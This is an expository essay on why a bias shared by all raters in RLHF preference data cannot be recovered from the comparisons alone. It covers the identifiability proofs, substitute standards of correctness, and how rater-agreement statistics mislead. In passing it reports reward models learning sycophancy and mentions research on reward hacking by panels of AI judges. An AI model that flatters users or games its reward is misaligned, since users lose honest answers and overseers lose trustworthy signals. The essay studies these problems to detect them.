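# Detecting bias that all raters share in preference-based reward learning when no ground truth exists

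## What a shared rater bias is, and what to measure it against

Preference-based reward learning trains AI language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, rather than on answers already known to be right. It is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT. Developers rely on it for qualities that no program can score, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is sensible.

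Raters can all be wrong in the same direction. If nearly all of them favour long answers, or answers that agree with the user, training rewards those traits as part of what makes an answer good. Someone would probably notice this eventually on a task with a right answer, but many tasks have no right answer to check against. It is then hard to find the bias, or even to say what would make it a bias.

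### From comparisons to a trained model

A *rater* reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each pick is a *preference comparison*. An AI model that does the same job is an *AI judge*. Much recent evidence about bias comes from AI judges and may not apply to people.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers first take a model that can only continue text and train it on roughly 10,000 examples of following instructions. Next they collect comparisons and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any response a single numerical score. In the third step, the instruction-following model, now called the *policy*, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores these responses in place of the raters, who never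 see them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical rule from 1952, connects the comparisons to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a score gap of 1.0, the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2.0 it wins 88% of the time. The gap equals the *log-odds* of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of its chance divided by the chance of the opposite choice. For example, log(0.73/0.27) is about 1.0. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of these chances. Training fits the reward model's predicted chances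 to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The policy is then trained to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, has the same goal but trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

This arithmetic treats every comparison as a noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap between two responses, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) observe in *BA-DPO*. The data show which response a rater chose but not why, so if raters consistently favour answers signed with names that suggest one demographic group, the arithmetic counts the signature as a mark of quality.

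### Random error, individual bias and shared bias

A *cue* is a feature of a response, such as its length, that may sway raters for reasons other than quality. When a rater compares a long answer with a short one of equal quality, three things can make the long one seem better or worse. *Random error* changes from one judgement to the next, for example because the rater is tired or skims a paragraph. *Shared bias* is the leaning towards length that all raters have in common, and *individual bias* is the amount by which this rater's leaning differs from the average rater's.

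Suppose the shared bias is 0.8 in log-odds, individual biases scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.6, and random error has a standard deviation of 1.8, about what the Bradley-Terry model implies. Averaging over independent raters then leaves the following.

| Raters averaged | Shared bias | Typical remainder of individual bias | Typical remainder of random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
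| 9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 900 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Raters record choices rather than impressions, but the result is similar. As votes accumulate, the long answer's share settles near 68%, and a reward model fitted to those votes scores it about 0.74 higher than an equally good answer. This gap is slightly below 0.8 because differences between raters pull the average vote toward 50%. Adding raters makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

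The *tilt* is the average log-odds by which raters, or a reward model, favour responses with a cue. In this example the raters' tilt equals their shared bias only because the two answers were constructed to be equally good. Long answers often do contain more useful material, so a tilt measured on real data mixes deserved preference with bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot separate the two.

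Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses nearly the same decomposition for any panel of evaluators, human or machine, but adds a middle layer for biases that panel members share with each other but not with the wider population. They may share these biases because they trained together or, for AI judges, learned from the same data. In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators have varying biases that correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgements cuts random error to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The panel therefore looks far more certain than any one member but is almost as biased. A bias common to one contractor's workforce is shared bias within that contractor's data, but an auditor could expose it by comparing those raters with others recruited elsewhere, which wouldn't work for a bias that everyone has.

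Authors use the terms "bias" and "noise" differently, which can mislead readers. As Arbuzov notes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and co-authors count only the error common to all evaluators as bias, and treat stable differences between evaluators as a kind of noise.

Raters can share a bias without influencing one another, so keeping them apart does not prevent it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why, using the example of raters whose preferences shift under stressful working conditions. If the shifts are independent and scatter evenly around a stable preference, they average out as labels accumulate. If most of them go the same way, their effect survives aggregation even when the raters' states are independent. Correlation between raters adds to the problem by reducing how much each extra label contributes. The same reasoning applies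 whatever causes the shifts. The paper offers the stress effect as a hypothesis with an audit plan, and presents no evidence that stress has biased any particular dataset.

For human labelling in general, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits error into parts belonging to the item, the annotator and the occasion. In its examples, people mark claims true or false. An annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and fractures, which is annotator error. Another accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then denies it on a second pass, which is occasion error. A shared bias would have to show up in the item part, since only that part affects every annotator. It could easily be misread there, because the paper interprets item error as ambiguity or difficulty, and a set of long-versus-short pairs that every rater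 gets wrong need not be ambiguous or difficult.

### Tasks with an outcome and tasks without

*Ground truth* is a record, independent of the raters' judgement, of which response was better. For some tasks, a program can easily provide it by running tests on code or comparing a sum with the right total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training models this way, adds retrieval to the tasks a program can check. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) arranges tasks on a scale of verifiability. In *fully verifiable* tasks, the question determines the answer. In *ideally verifiable* tasks, a solution may be hard to find, but a checker can recognise it. *Unverifiable* tasks have no efficient checker.

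The last group is large. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) puts the vast majority of real-world tasks outside the reach of a checking program. Some of these tasks may still have an outcome to measure against, and where the outcome is missing, the reasons differ. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can follow only one piece of advice, so nobody sees how the other would have turned out. A patient reader could check each statement in a summary of a 300-page report, but whether the summary kept what mattered is a judgement, and a rater who has not read the report has to rely mostly on the surface of the summary. No later event settles which answer to a moral question was better. Research judgement falls somewhere in between, because an approved project does eventually succeed or fail, though this takes years and depends partly on luck. A rejected project leaves no record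 of how it would have turned out.

In *Lecture 8* of a course built on the textbook, Lambert describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". Developers therefore rely on raters most where nobody can detect the raters' errors. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that in open-ended writing, which has no checker, optimised models tend to drift towards fluent but poor text.

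Even when a task has a checkable answer, only some qualities of a solution can be checked. Tests show whether code runs correctly on the cases they cover, but not whether a colleague could maintain it. A maths answer can be correct but badly explained. When raters compare two correct solutions, they are therefore judging qualities for which there is no ground truth.

### Four things to measure against

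Calling a shared leaning a bias implies that it departs from some standard. Without ground truth, an auditor has to choose a substitute, or *stand-in standard*. Four are in common use, and an auditor can reach different conclusions about the same raters depending on which one they choose.

The most official standard is the written rating instructions. OpenAI published its full set for InstructGPT, which explains how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. If raters are instructed to prefer the shorter of two equally informative answers but choose the longer, they have departed from the standard, whatever anyone thinks of length. Such guidance is increasingly broken into a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for grading a response. But instructions don't settle every case. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*,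 point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and each could claim to be following the instructions. The instructions may also be the source of the bias. If a guide praises thoroughness, raters will reward length, and an audit against that guide won't count this as an error. Most such guides are never published, so an outsider may have nothing to audit against.

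The second standard is the raters' own judgement, given more time or more information, which avoids relying on anyone else's taste. If hurried raters choose the longer summary but choose the shorter one after reading the source document, then by this standard their first choice was biased. This works only if reflection weakens the bias. If raters prefer long answers because they believe length shows effort, more time may not change that preference, and might even help them find better arguments for it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two sets of human ratings was systematic rather than random, so there is something to test.

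An auditor can also declare in advance that a feature should carry no weight. The clearest case is the order in which two responses appear on the screen. Swapping the order leaves both responses unchanged, so nothing about them can justify a preference for whichever comes first. Order is also an unusually harmless cue, because its effect can be balanced out. Arbuzov shows that swapping the order cancels a judge's position bias but does not reduce a bias towards wordiness. With a first-place advantage of 1.0 and a true quality gap of 1.0, the better response wins 69% of the time if each order is shown half the time, compared with 73% without position bias. The signal is weaker, but neither response is favoured. The damaging cues are those that stay with a response when the order changes, such as the names, personas, language varieties, formatting and length listed by Ferrara and colleagues.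 An auditor may declare any of these irrelevant. If the feature is length, the whole preference for longer answers then counts as bias, even the part that exists because they contain more information. Ferrara and colleagues state that choosing the feature, and how often the trained model should display it, are normative decisions that cannot be derived from the labels.

The fourth standard is ground truth from a similar task whose answers can be checked. One of Lambert's examples is a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only, where a few lines of code can check which response complied. An auditor could collect many pairs in which the longer response broke the rule, count how often raters choose it anyway, and use the result to estimate how much length sways them on advice or summaries. This assumes that the bias is the same on both kinds of task. It may not be, because raters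 can also check the answers to a checkable task, and so have less need for cues such as length. The estimate therefore plausibly understates the bias on tasks where raters have little else to go by, though it could also overstate it.

An auditor studying length might find that raters broke no instruction, stood by their choices on reflection, violated a declaration that length should not matter, and often chose the long wrong answer on lowercase tests. These findings can all be true because each uses a different standard, so a claim to have found a shared bias is incomplete unless it names the standard.

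### Can a preference that everyone holds be a mistake?

One objection is that looking for a bias shared by all raters is confused. On this view, if the purpose of training is to give people what they prefer, and everybody prefers longer answers, then longer answers are better in the only sense that matters. An auditor who overrules the raters is substituting personal taste for everyone else's. Economists have developed a form of this position. Bernheim describes a framework, built with Antonio Rangel, that defines a person's welfare directly in terms of what the person chooses, without appeal to well-being or to objectives behind the choice.

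The position has a gap for raters that it doesn't have for shoppers, because a shopper chooses for herself, while a rater usually works for pay on behalf of users she will never meet. Lambert lists as open questions whether workplace labels transfer to end users at all, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. A shared tilt in the ratings can accurately reflect what raters like and still be wrong about what users would want. Lambert also cites two older objections from economics. Amartya Sen argued that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and Albert Hirschman argued that people have preferences about their preferences, so someone may pick the flattering answer every time and wish that they didn't.

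The choice-based view can still treat some choices as mistakes. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) addresses choices that reverse under conditions that should not matter. It describes each choice by the set of options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the choice environment that may affect behaviour but that a planner acting for the person would regard as irrelevant. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. Where choices reverse, the two options are left unranked. To rank some of these pairs, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices made in "suspect" situations, where the person misperceived the options through inattention, faulty memory or a bad forecast. The evidence for discarding a choice has to come from outside the choices, such as a test showing that the person ignored critical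 information. A choice made in a suspect situation is then a mistake if the person's choices in sound situations contradict it. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who steps off the kerb after looking only to the left, which is not evidence that the visitor wants to be run over.

Much of what people call rater bias fits this description. A rater who picks the longer summary without noticing that it contradicts the source believes she is choosing an accurate one, so her mistake is about what the options are. Bernheim and Rangel also test whether a feature may count as an ancillary condition by asking whether it would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. Screen order and a rater's fatigue pass this test, but length fails because it reaches the user along with the response. Treating length as irrelevant therefore requires a separate value judgement.

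However, the framework never overrules a choice that nothing contradicts, which seriously limits its use for detecting a shared bias. If raters favour long answers whether or not they are hurried or informed, long answers count as better under the framework. Bernheim and Rangel make one exception. When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with dementia, they would substitute the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. It seems natural to extend this to lay raters who judge specialist research, with experts as the substitutes, but somebody would have to decide whose decision-making is sound.

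In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to trying to work out what people would have chosen had they reasoned without error, and they consider Bernheim and Rangel's proposal closely related to this approach. They recall an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students offered a choice between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The framing doesn't justify a twofold difference, but we can't tell from this whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

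Perfect reasoning may not reveal an undistorted preference either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, yet there may be no calculation that determines which is better overall. If he then follows his inclination towards whichever is more prominent, he violates no principle of sound reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden, undistorted preference for an investigator to recover. But *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* considers this objection along with four others and maintains that informed preferences can still serve as the measure of welfare.

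For an auditor of raters, the criticism applies most strongly to the second standard, the raters' own judgement on reflection. Suppose raters favour a warm tone in the afternoon and a brisk one in the morning. That reversal is good evidence that the time of day affects the data, but it doesn't show that there is some amount of warmth the raters really want, and more thinking time might just produce a third answer. The criticism is much weaker where the options have an objective ranking, as Infante and colleagues acknowledge. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to find the cheapest, and few people would hesitate to call that a mistake. Raters make a similar mistake when they prefer a summary because they missed its false statements. Those who prefer a warm summary may be closer to Joe, and for them an auditor can show that the preference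 changes with an irrelevant condition but not what the preference should be.

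## What the comparisons alone can and cannot settle

An auditor who has chosen a standard still has to measure how far the raters depart from it, and the easiest place to look is the comparisons already collected. But a reward model can't find a bias that all its raters share, however many comparisons it is trained on. A few lines of algebra are enough to prove that comparisons determine how raters' biases differ from one another, but not the part they have in common.

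### A shift that changes no vote

Ferrara and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model and give each rater one extra number. Let r(A) be the quality of response A, and let δ(A) be 1 if A has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Rater k has a bias θₖ towards the cue, so

log-odds that rater k picks A over B = r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × (δ(A) − δ(B))

For example, the cue might be length. If both responses are long or both are short, the last term is zero and the rater judges by quality alone. In a mixed pair, where only A is long, the log-odds are r(A) − r(B) + θₖ.

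Suppose we raise the quality of every long response by a constant c and lower every rater's bias by the same c. On a mixed pair, the log-odds become (r(A) + c) − r(B) + (θₖ − c), and the two c's cancel. On a pair of long responses, both qualities rise by c, so their difference doesn't change. On a pair of short responses, neither quality changes. Different values of the average bias therefore predict the same votes, which makes it *non-identifiable*, meaning that no amount of this data can determine it.

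Suppose three raters compare long answers with short ones and choose the long answer 65%, 73% and 80% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Each row below fits these figures exactly.

| Quality gained by being long | Bias of rater 1 | Bias of rater 2 | Bias of rater 3 | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
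| 2.0 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

In the first row, length adds no value, but the raters favor longer answers anyway. In the second, longer answers are better, and the raters are right on average. In the last, all three raters undervalue length, so the votes don't show even the direction of the shared bias.

Pairs of equal length are free of length bias, but they cannot separate that bias from a real effect of length on quality. They only rank long answers against other long answers, and short against short. How long answers compare with short ones has to come from mixed pairs, which the bias affects. An auditor could learn what quality looks like from equal-length pairs and apply that to mixed pairs, but this assumes that length itself adds nothing to quality, which is the point in dispute.

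Ferrara and colleagues prove that the shift by c is also the only freedom of this kind. All best-fitting explanations must give every recorded vote the same probability. When two raters have judged the same mixed pair, moving from one such explanation to another changes the quality gap between the two responses by the same amount for both raters, because they saw the same responses. To keep the vote probabilities unchanged, each rater's bias must move by that amount in the opposite direction, so the difference between the two biases stays fixed. The same holds for the second rater and a third if they share a mixed pair. If such links connect all the raters, every bias shifts by the same constant.

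Raters' leanings can be compared only if a chain of shared mixed pairs connects the raters. If two contractors' workforces never judge the same mixed pair, the votes determine the leanings within each workforce only up to a separate unknown constant, so they can't show which workforce leans further. Assigning raters to pairs at random normally prevents this.

The choice of constant strongly affects the trained model. In DPO, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Moving c from bias into quality multiplies the ideal policy's odds of giving a response with the cue, rather than the same response without it, by e^(c/β). At β = 0.1, the value Ferrara and colleagues use, a shift of 0.1 multiplies those odds by 2.7, and a shift of 1.0, the distance between the first two rows of the table, multiplies them by about 22,000.

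### What the votes do determine

An auditor can still use the votes to rank the quality of responses that are alike in the cue, and to find each rater's total lean, which is the quality gained from the cue plus that rater's bias. Subtracting one lean from another removes the quality, so the votes show how far each rater's bias is above or below the average, but not how large any rater's bias is. In the three-rater example, the auditor can report that the raters favour length by 1.0 on average and that rater 3 leans 0.4 further than the average. The auditor cannot tell how much of the 1.0 is quality and how much is bias.

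Ferrara and colleagues tested such estimates on sixty simulated raters with planted biases. The estimates correlated with the planted values at 0.95 for one cue and 0.98 for another. A correlation doesn't change when the same constant is added to every estimate, so these results only test the differences between raters, which votes can determine. This kind of audit also needs a record of who cast each vote. MultiPref, in which four of 227 people judged each pair, is one of the few public comparison datasets with such a record.

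A standard reward model has no term for bias. Its score for a response doesn't depend on who is judging, so it can't represent what is peculiar to rater 3. It can represent the part the raters share, as a bonus for length. Fitted to the pooled votes of the three raters, it would score a long answer about 0.98 above an otherwise identical short one. Using that score as the reward amounts to assuming the second row of the table, where raters are right on average, without any evidence for that row over the others.

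Methods that correct for differences between raters leave this bonus alone. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, worked with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses from 0 to 100. Some people use the whole scale and others crowd their scores near the top, so Raj gives each rater a slope and an offset:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

Six ratings from one person are too few to estimate either number reliably. The method therefore pulls each rater's estimate towards the population average. The rater's estimate gets the weight τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² measures how much raters truly vary and V measures how uncertain this rater's estimate is. If V is three times τ², the weight is 0.25, and an offset estimated at ten points above average shrinks to 2.5 points above.

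Across 1,394 raters, fitting a separate slope and offset for each person cut the typical error in predicting their scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, compared with using one slope and offset for everybody. Both methods ranked 68.34% of pairs in the right order. Raj proves that the two shares must be equal, because multiplying scores by a positive factor and adding a constant never changes which response comes first. If the underlying reward model scores a padded answer above a better short one, the padded answer stays on top for every rater. The error figure can't reveal this bias either if all raters share it, because it compares predictions with the raters' own scores and so counts a prediction that reproduces their shared taste as accurate. The method does improve predictions of individual raters' numerical scores, but on MultiPref, where people compared responses, the gain was only 0.5%.

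Even estimates of how raters' biases differ depend on the assumption that a bias adds a constant amount to the log-odds. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who notice some differences between responses and overlook others. If their attention varies from one comparison to the next, there may be no set of scores that reproduces their choices, and the best Bradley-Terry fit can reverse the raters' actual ranking. Choice rates alone are then not enough to separate quality from attention or from a habit of choosing a default.

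### The same limit for panels of AI judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that collecting scores instead of choices does not solve the problem for a panel of AI judges, even though a score contains more information. They write each judge's score as the response's true quality, plus an offset for that judge on that prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. Adding any quantity h to the quality of each response and subtracting the same h from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

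For example, three judges might give response A scores of 7, 8 and 9, and response B scores of 5, 6 and 7. A may be two points better, with the judges differing only in how generous they are. Or the responses may be equally good, with the judges also sharing a bias that adds one point to A's scores and subtracts one from B's. Both explanations produce the same scores, so disagreement among the judges can't reveal the shared bias.

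This result is broader in one respect than the one for comparisons, because h can be any pattern over responses that averages to zero over the candidates for a prompt, whereas Ferrara and colleagues' constant applies to one declared cue. The shared error could follow length on one prompt and a confident tone on the next, even if nobody had thought of either.

### Goals and errors in behaviour generally

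An older and more general result lies behind both of these. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer with perfect knowledge of how a person behaves could work out what the person wants. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. In rating, such a planner would describe someone whose clicks have nothing to do with what she thinks of the responses.

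Preferring the simplest explanation of raters' choices doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are very simple. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts this way; in another, her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. Reversing both the goal and the way she pursues it adds only a few symbols to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish the sensible explanation from its mirror image.

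They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of each human bias. This step is weaker, and they offer it as a conjecture, since an explanation can be long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour, as may be true in physics. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would do little to help someone auditing raters, because "length adds 1.0 to quality and the average bias is zero" is about as short as "length adds nothing and the average bias is 1.0".

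Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. The model in Ferrara and colleagues' theorem already includes a strong assumption of this kind, that raters respond to quality and depart from it only by a fixed lean towards one cue. This assumption rules out the absurd explanations and reduces an unlimited ambiguity to one unknown number.

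Later work tested which assumptions are enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They used simulated agents that moved around a small grid with rewards on some squares and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. One method used 7,000 demonstrations with known goals to learn how the agents planned, then inferred the goals behind 1,000 others. Acting on the inferred goals earned 89.5% of the maximum reward on average. A second method had no known goals and started from the assumption that the agents were close to optimal, which earned 86.4%. Assuming a perfect planner earned 67.0%, and assuming a noisy but unbiased one earned 79.7%. When the second method was run without its near-optimal starting point, it earned 2.6%.

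For auditing raters, supplying known goals is more promising than assuming that raters are close to right. Assuming they are close to right excludes the mirror image, but it still allows a moderate shared bias, and in practice it pushes the estimate towards no bias. Supplying known goals corresponds to the fourth stand-in standard, ground truth from similar tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses known goals, but learns to infer reward directly from behaviour without building a separate model of the person. With or without such a model, people must err in the same way on the tasks with known goals as on the tasks being audited. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

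A person's error can help an observer infer what she prefers if the form of the error is already known. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone standing near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes related methods that infer the reward together with a person's mistaken beliefs about how the world works. However, the observer has to know beforehand that the person is an optimist, and that kind of knowledge is missing when raters share a bias of unknown size.

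### More data, larger models and held-out tests

The usual remedies in machine learning, such as collecting more data, address sampling error rather than bias that all raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a rater bias that moves the choice rate on a pair from 50% to 53%. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and the shift is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 votes, it is about 0.16 points, and the rate is clearly above 50%. The reward model then learns, with high confidence, an advantage of 0.12 in log-odds that comes from the bias.

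A larger model doesn't help either, because it only reduces fitting error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the reward function a developer would get from unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to fit them perfectly. If raters favour responses that agree with the user, this reward function does too, because it is by definition the best description of what raters prefer. A small model might reproduce the bias imperfectly, and a larger one would reproduce it more accurately. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create this bias, so adding other kinds of pairs doesn't remove it.

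Developers usually check a reward model by setting aside some comparisons, training on the rest, and counting how often the model predicts the votes it hasn't seen. This *held-out accuracy* is a good test for many faults, such as memorising the training data. But choosing reward models by held-out accuracy favours those that have learned a shared bias, because the held-out votes contain the bias too. For example, when the three raters above judge pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, a reward model that always favours the long answer predicts 73% of their votes. A model that correctly scores the two answers as equal can only guess, and gets 50%.

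The grid experiments also show that a method can predict behavior better while getting the goals almost entirely wrong. Shah and colleagues tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different wall positions. For an agent that planned perfectly, the version without the near-optimal starting point predicted 72.4% of moves, against 63.6% for the version with it. Yet acting on the goals inferred without that starting point earned 2.6% of the maximum reward, against 88.5% with it. The true goals were known because the agents were simulated. With human raters on a task without ground truth, an auditor would have only the prediction scores and would choose the wrong model.

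Splitting held-out accuracy by cue is more informative. Ferrara and colleagues compare how well a trained model predicts votes on pairs that differ in the cue and on pairs that don't. On MultiPref, with human raters and length as the cue, ordinary DPO produced an accuracy gap of about 13 percentage points in a small model and 9 in a larger one. This gap suggests the model has learned to rely on length, but it doesn't show that the reliance is a mistake, since the same gap would appear if long answers were better and raters could easily tell.

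### Information that can break the tie

The votes determine everything except one constant per cue, so one correct number from another source, such as a single rater's bias, is enough to settle each cue. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from raters known to be unbiased. If rater 1 in the example is unbiased, length adds 0.6 to quality and the other two raters have biases of 0.4 and 0.8. If rater 3 is unbiased instead, length adds 1.4 and the other two undervalue it. If the rater assumed to be unbiased is not, the estimate is off by the full amount of that rater's bias, and the error cannot be detected from the votes. More generally, an *anchor* is a judgement from a source whose errors are believed to be independent of the raters' errors, and that belief must be justified separately.

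Knowing the quality gap on some pairs works just as well. If an auditor can establish that the long and short answers are equally good, the first row of the table is correct and the average bias is 1.0. The auditor might check answers against ground truth, where it exists, or edit a response so that only its length changes, though it is hard to lengthen an answer without making it better or worse.

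An auditor can also change the conditions of rating instead of just observing. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proposes varying raters' time, information and access to AI assistance, and recording their response times. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a similar ambiguity, in which a passive observer cannot distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. It proposes intervening on the reward to tell them apart.

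Interventions of this sort can reveal only the bias that they change. Suppose extra reading time reduces the average lean towards length from 1.0 to 0.4. If the value of length to the reader hasn't changed, hurry caused 0.6 of the lean. The remaining 0.4 could be quality, bias or any mixture, because the careful votes don't determine the split either. An auditor who treats careful judgement as the standard can stop there, but one who suspects that careful raters are also biased needs other evidence.

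Labels that answer a different question can also help, but they can single out one solution without removing a bias. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study reward models that estimate both a response's average quality and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of these two quantities, because a quality gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 for each response predicts the same 76% choice rate as a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response, indicating whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar, are enough to determine both quantities. In their experiments, these labels, which they call anchors, came from other reward models or from AI judges' ratings. The proof doesn't require the anchors' errors to be independent of the raters' errors.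 If the source of the anchors also favours long answers, the equations will still have a unique solution, but it will be biased.

Finally, a developer can choose the constant, for example by deciding that a name in a signature should carry no weight, or that the trained model should use names from two groups equally often. Ferrara and colleagues show that imposing such a target changes the policy without changing how well the model fits any of the votes, so a good fit is not evidence that the developer chose the right target.

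## How to read agreement among raters

Agreement among raters is mostly useful for finding errors that they don't share. Developers who publish preference comparisons usually report how often their raters agreed and treat a high rate as a sign of good data, even though a bias that all raters share can raise that rate.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percentage agreement* is the share of pairs on which two raters chose the same response. It needs a correction, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* supplies one:

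kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each ignored the responses but kept their usual habits, such as choosing the first response 60% of the time. If two raters each choose the first response half the time and agree on 75% of pairs, kappa is 0.5. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. It works with any number of raters, with missing votes and with graded scales.

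Percent agreement and kappa can diverge sharply on the same data. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 400 test situations and both marked the user's stated preference as still valid in every one. Their agreement was 100%, but kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100% when both raters use only the same label, so the formula divides zero by zero. We can't tell from these data whether the two would have agreed on a situation where the preference was no longer valid.

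Correlation is a poor substitute for agreement coefficients such as alpha. If one rater always scores two points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports correlations of 0.17 to 0.18 between three annotators of emotional text, which the researchers had first described as low but positive agreement. The annotators' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and alpha, which counts such differences in average as disagreement, was 0.014.

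Kappa's correction for chance doesn't remove a shared bias. Suppose two raters each pick the longer response 85% of the time and ignore everything else. They agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. If the longer response appears first half the time and the analyst records each choice as "first" or "second", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.49, often called moderate agreement. If the analyst records the same choices as "longer" or "shorter", chance agreement is 74.5% and kappa is zero. Recoding by a suspected cue can therefore show that the cue accounts for the agreement, but not whether the raters were wrong, since they could have voted the same way if the longer responses really were better.

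### Reliability and validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It argues that teams rely on agreement as their main signal of quality, and that treating agreement as evidence of validity is a mistake. Annotators can agree because they all misread the concept, make the same flawed assumption or resolve an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

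The textbook definition of reliability makes shared bias easy to miss. As Chew and colleagues explain, reliability in classical test theory is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. Nobody observes the true scores, so analysts estimate reliability from how closely repeated measurements match. Anything these measurements share then counts as true score, including a preference for longer responses that every rater has.

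AI judges raise the same problem. In Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), *Agents-as-Peers*, twelve language models scored one another's answers, and the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.61. The researchers call this a measure of reliability rather than validity, because judges may share preferences, training data or systematic errors. They could check validity on two sets of questions with known answers, where the panel's average scores correlated with models' accuracy at 0.90 and 0.87. Agreement accompanied validity on those two sets, but the study had no comparable check for its open-ended questions.

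### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab put the difference into two short formulas for a panel of J AI judges. Each judge's error on a response is the sum of a part common to the whole panel and a part peculiar to that judge. If these parts are independent and the judges are equally noisy, then

variance of the panel's average error = shared variance + individual variance / J

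expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

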